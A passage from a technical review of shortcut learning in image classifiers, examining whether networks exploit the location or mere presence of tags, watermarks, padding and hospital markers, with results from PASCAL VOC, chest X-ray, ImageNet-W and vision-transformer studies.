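All attention weights are positive, so every term has the same sign as ⟨v, m⟩, and the model predicts the same class wherever the marker lies. An ordinary transformer with an absolute embedding can predict different classes for different locations because it adds the position vector to the token. The location then affects the content that attention passes on, as well as the weight each patch receives. A rotary encoding affects only the weights, as in the simplified model, so the network needs more layers and a border or landmark to convert relative offsets into an absolute location.

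### What experiments with a class-specific marker would add

None of the studies of Position-SHAP, trained networks or positional attention inserts a marker whose location identifies the class. CIFAR-10-Position comes closest, because the object's corner predicts some of the classes. A high Position-SHAP score on that dataset shows only that the position embedding contributed to the prediction. To test whether the network would predict the class associated with a corner even when the object there belongs to another class, researchers would have to move an object from its usual corner and record the prediction.

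The evidence from photographs is also ambiguous about which use of the encoding matters. When Mannes and colleagues exchanged position features between patches, they mislabelled the patches' locations and also disrupted the relations between neighbours. The loss of 24 to 31 points could come mostly from the disrupted relations, and it would then be weak evidence about whether a classifier tends to follow a marker's location.

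An experimenter could separate these uses by randomly shifting the position vectors during training. The network would have an absolute embedding, and each image would contain an aligned, class-specific square. At every step, the whole grid of vectors would shift by a random number of rows and columns, wrapping around at the edges. Neighbouring patches would almost always keep neighbouring vectors, so the network could still relate the parts of a digit, but no vector would belong to a fixed place in the image. If addresses cause the shortcut, the shifts should greatly reduce the gap between matched and swapped accuracy. A large remaining gap would suggest that the network had located the square relative to the digit, and repeating the experiment with digits at random places would test that.

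## Whether the laboratory results hold for markers in real datasets

In the white-square and one-pixel experiments, every class has a marker, and its location differs by class. Markers are rarely arranged this way in collected photographs. More often, a tag or watermark appears in many pictures of one class and in few or no pictures of other classes, so a network can do well by detecting the tag anywhere in the image. If the tag is always in the same corner, its presence, appearance and location all predict the class, and an experimenter has to move it to find out whether the network relies on its location.

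### The source tag on horse photographs

Researchers long used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, as a benchmark. About a fifth of its horse photographs have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left because they come from the same horse-themed website. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined how two classifiers responded to the tag.

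One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small local features and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Both were scored by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest. On horses they did almost equally well, with the Fisher vector classifier at 80.5 per cent and the network at 81.6. Over all 20 classes, the network scored 72.1 per cent and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0. The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so the benchmark was a matched test set and could not reveal the shortcut.

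Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer classified it as a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Erasing the tag hardly affected the convolutional network.

These edits show that the tag's presence influenced the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed and added the tag but did not move it to another corner, so they did not test location separately. The design of the Fisher vector classifier gives some reason to suspect that location mattered. It describes each image eight times, once as a whole, once for each of three strips and once for each of four quarters. Each description has its own weights, much like the positions in a flattened feature map. The classifier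 could have learned "tag in the lower left" from the weights for that quarter or "tag anywhere" from the weights for the whole image. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that the division into areas encouraged rules tied to location, because the same classifier also relied on water at the bottom of boat pictures and plain sky in the top half of aeroplane pictures.

The convolutional network's resistance to the tags is weak evidence that convolution itself helps. The network had already learned to recognise zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet, and the researchers fine-tuned it on a different edition of PASCAL VOC, using crops and mirror images that moved any tags around.

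*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) describes a similar shortcut with watermarks in all four corners. The experimenters added watermarks to 10 per cent of the mares in a training set of mares and zebras, then searched for image segments that would change the prediction if altered. Of the watermarks they found this way, 29.6 per cent were at the bottom left, 25.9 per cent at the top left, and 22.2 per cent in each of the right-hand corners. These percentages match counts of 8, 7, 6 and 6 out of 27, so no corner clearly stands out. If the experimenters used the corners equally often, the classifier seems to have learned from the watermark's presence rather than its position.

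### Padding around aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a different shortcut in the convolutional network that probably does involve location. The network needs square images, so they shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. This padding is part of the input image, unlike the zeros that convolutional layers add around their feature maps. For aeroplanes, the padding was often a smooth band of blue sky, and the heatmaps showed that the network treated these bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

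To check, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the average aeroplane score the most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did. They then tried the same fillings on photographs without aeroplanes. About 3,800 were landscape photographs, which need filling at the top and bottom, and about 900 were portrait photographs, which need filling at the sides. Bands of constant colour raised the aeroplane score more on the landscape photographs than on the portrait ones.

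Similar bands therefore had different effects in different places. Of these cases, this one comes closest to testing the effect of location, but landscape and portrait photographs also differ in what they show. Adding bands to the top and bottom of square photographs, and then to the sides of the same photographs, would remove that difference. The network is a variant of AlexNet, whose flattened head can easily weight the top of an image differently from the sides.

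A network could also learn a purely positional shortcut in medical image segmentation, where it labels every pixel as, say, organ or background. If every training image is cropped so that the organ lies in the centre, a pixel's distance from the border predicts its label whatever the pixel shows. The organ's position in the crop is accidental, although its position in the body can be legitimate evidence. Zero padding would help the network measure the distance from the border. Islam and colleagues' networks reproduced a central blob better with zero padding than without padding. Testing on crops with the organ off-centre would reveal the shortcut, and repeating the training with another kind of padding would show how much the zeros contributed.

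### Markers on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays have markers that look more like the laboratory ones. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) notes that text, markers and medical equipment often appear in the corners of these images and could become shortcuts if they correlate with the diagnosis. The same paper uses a laboratory marker called "Location Dot", a circle whose position in a CIFAR-10 image depends on the class. But the X-ray markers resemble this dot only in appearance unless their position also depends on the diagnosis.

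If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, a marker that identifies the hospital also helps to predict the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well convolutional networks trained to screen for pneumonia worked on images from other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, 112,120 of them from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in the United States.

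An invented example shows how strong this cue can be. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and 30 per cent of A's patients have pneumonia but only 2 per cent of B's. A network that recognises the hospital and nothing else gives all of A's images the same high score and all of B's the same low score. Of the 320 images with pneumonia, 300 come from A, compared with 700 of the 1,680 without it. If we pick one image from each group and break ties at random, the chance that the image with pneumonia has the higher score is

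(0.938 × 0.583) + ½ × (0.938 × 0.417 + 0.063 × 0.583) ≈ 0.76

Guessing would give 0.5. Within either hospital, the network cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, even though it seems to have learned something about pneumonia.

The marker's shape, lettering or location could each identify the hospital. Location would be the cue if, for example, staff at hospitals A and B used identical markers but put them in opposite corners. Comparing accuracy between hospitals cannot show which cue the network uses, because hospitals also differ in their equipment and patients. Erasing the markers would show whether the network uses them at all. To isolate the effect of location, researchers would have to move each marker to the corner used by the other hospital and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

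### The carton watermark in ImageNet

In ImageNet's training set, many photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that these watermarks name carton factories or their contacts. None of the carton images in the validation set has one, so they test whether a model can recognise cartons without the watermark. ResNet-50 classifies 48 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76 per cent of images across all 1,000 classes.

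Li and colleagues made a watermarked version of the whole validation set, called ImageNet-W, by writing the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across every image in half-transparent white. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points. The watermark partly covers the objects, which could explain some of that fall. But the average probability the network assigned to "carton" rose from 0.07 per cent to about 7.6 per cent, which covering the objects would not explain on its own.

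This marker is much larger than the laboratory markers. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the text has a font size of 36 on a 224-pixel image and starts at 1 per cent of the image's width. Six characters of that size are about 216 pixels wide, so they nearly span the image and cover about 15 per cent of its area. By comparison, the white square covers 2 per cent of an MNIST image, and the single pixel covers about 0.1 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image.

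Li and colleagues conclude that the watermark's presence, and not its content, is the shortcut. Their own comparison of different texts on ResNet-50 suggests that appearance matters a good deal:

| Watermark text | Overall accuracy, change in points | Carton accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times in Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
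| "Shortcut" twice in Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | −6.4 | +8 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

The network does not need the exact words from the training images, but it responds most strongly to dense characters that look like them. The cue therefore seems to be writing with a particular appearance. The validation set has only 50 carton images, so the gain of 4 percentage points with Arabic text amounts to two images.

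These tests always put the watermark in the same place. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added seven characters in one of four scripts at random positions in 998 ImageNet photographs. They measured how well each class score of 20 pretrained networks, including two transformers, distinguished the watermarked images from the originals. Nearly all the networks had class scores that responded strongly to Chinese characters, including up to 285 of the 1,000 scores in GoogLeNet. The affected classes included monitors, brooms, aprons and safes, which may help explain why accuracy on ImageNet-W falls by more than carton predictions rise.

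This shortcut therefore does not require a fixed location. But seven Chinese characters at the font size of 30 used by Bykov and colleagues are about 210 pixels wide, which leaves only about 14 pixels of horizontal movement, so the random placement was mostly vertical. Bykov and colleagues also do not report results by position, so the networks could still respond more strongly to a watermark in the centre.

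*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that photographs of cartons often have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner. This marker is a better candidate for a positional test because it is small enough to move to any corner and usually appears far from the centre of the object.

### Architecture and training on ImageNet-W

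Li and colleagues tested both convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet-W. The most useful comparisons are between networks with similar training. In the table, RegNet is a large convolutional network, MoCo v3 is a method of pretraining without labels, and SWAG is pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The last two columns give the change in percentage points when the watermark is added:

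| Training | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Overall change | Carton change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ImageNet labels | RegNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 |
| ImageNet labels | ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ImageNet labels | ViT-B/16 | 81.0% | −6.7 | +26 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6% | −20.7 | +44 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | −16.0 | +22 |
| SWAG, only last layer retrained | RegNet | 84.6% | −6.5 | +22 |
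| SWAG, only last layer retrained | ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | −7.7 | +18 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | RegNet | 86.8% | −4.5 | +30 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | ViT-B/16 | 85.2% | −5.4 | +24 |

Among the networks trained on ImageNet labels, the transformers lost much less accuracy overall than the convolutional networks, the reverse of the white-square ranking. After SWAG pretraining, RegNet did about a point better than the transformer. Training also changed the results within a single architecture, as ViT-B/16 lost 16.0 points after MoCo v3 and 4.6 after pretraining as a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of images.

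This supports the view that training can matter more than architecture, but for a cue that does not require location. Some ImageNet classes have such watermarks in their training images, but according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, the watermarks are generally in the centre. Their location therefore barely helps distinguish the classes, and a transformer probably gained little from using it. So the results cannot show whether position encodings make a transformer more vulnerable to a tag whose location differs between classes.

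### Finding the patches a transformer relies on

The horse tag went unnoticed until researchers looked at heatmaps of a classifier's decisions. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026, propose another way to find such hidden cues, designed for transformers. They delete one patch token at a time and record the drop in the transformer's confidence in the correct class:

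Δ_k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

They then compare tokens outside the box that annotators drew around the object with tokens inside it:

average index = mean Δ outside / mean Δ inside

maximum index = largest Δ outside / largest Δ inside

If the most influential patch outside the object's box lowers confidence by 0.25 and the most influential one inside lowers it by 0.10, the maximum index is 2.5. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch overall lies outside the box. The researchers found ImageNet images in which that patch was part of a watermark.

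They applied the method to three networks with the same ViT-B/16 architecture. One had learned from labels, one was a masked autoencoder, and one was DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The averages were:

| Training | Maximum index, correctly classified images | Average index, correctly classified images | Maximum index, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
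| Masked autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The first two columns cover 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly, and the last covers 12,458 that at least one got wrong. On the first group, DINO relied much less on patches outside the object. The networks share an architecture, so the difference must come from training, but with only one network per method it is hard to know how much of it would remain if they were retrained. The masked autoencoder had the highest index on these images, yet it lost less accuracy on ImageNet-W than the ViT-B/16 trained on labels. A low score on one measure therefore does not guarantee a low score on the other.

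Kang and colleagues acknowledge that influence outside the object's box is only a proxy for a shortcut. The class "space bar" has one of the highest scores, but the rest of the keyboard is reasonable evidence for a space bar. The measure could also miss a real shortcut. The carton watermark runs across the carton, so it would mostly count as part of the object. A watermark the size of the one in ImageNet-W also touches about 42 of the 196 patches, so deleting one patch would leave the others for the network to use.

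Deleting a tag's tokens does not test whether the model relies on location, because it removes the tag's appearance and position together. In a transformer with absolute position embeddings, an experimenter could instead keep the tag's patches and give them position vectors from another corner. If this changed the prediction much more than doing the same to ordinary background patches, location would be part of the cue.

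### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on very large collections weakens the carton shortcut but does not remove it. Li and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels. The watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, depending on the version. LAION, the public collection used to train some of these versions, also contains watermarked carton photographs. But the probability CLIP gave to "carton", averaged over images from all classes, rose by no more than 0.03 points, so it rarely mistook other objects for cartons.

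*SwordBench* (2026) includes a test with CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained on images and text. The test overlays class names on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, so the word "church" might appear across a photograph of something else. It uses only combinations of object and word that greatly reduce accuracy, so the effect looks stronger than it would for a typical combination. Each class has its own word, and knowing the word's position doesn't help a model identify the class, so the cue is the word's appearance or meaning.

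Neither test puts an identical tag in a different fixed place for each class, so they don't show whether large pretrained models take positional shortcuts. Pawlowsky and colleagues were able to read patch coordinates from the final features of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which suggests that at least some of these models retain the position information such a shortcut needs. Researchers could test for the shortcut by training a classifier on these features with a different tag location for each class, then swapping the locations between classes in the test images.
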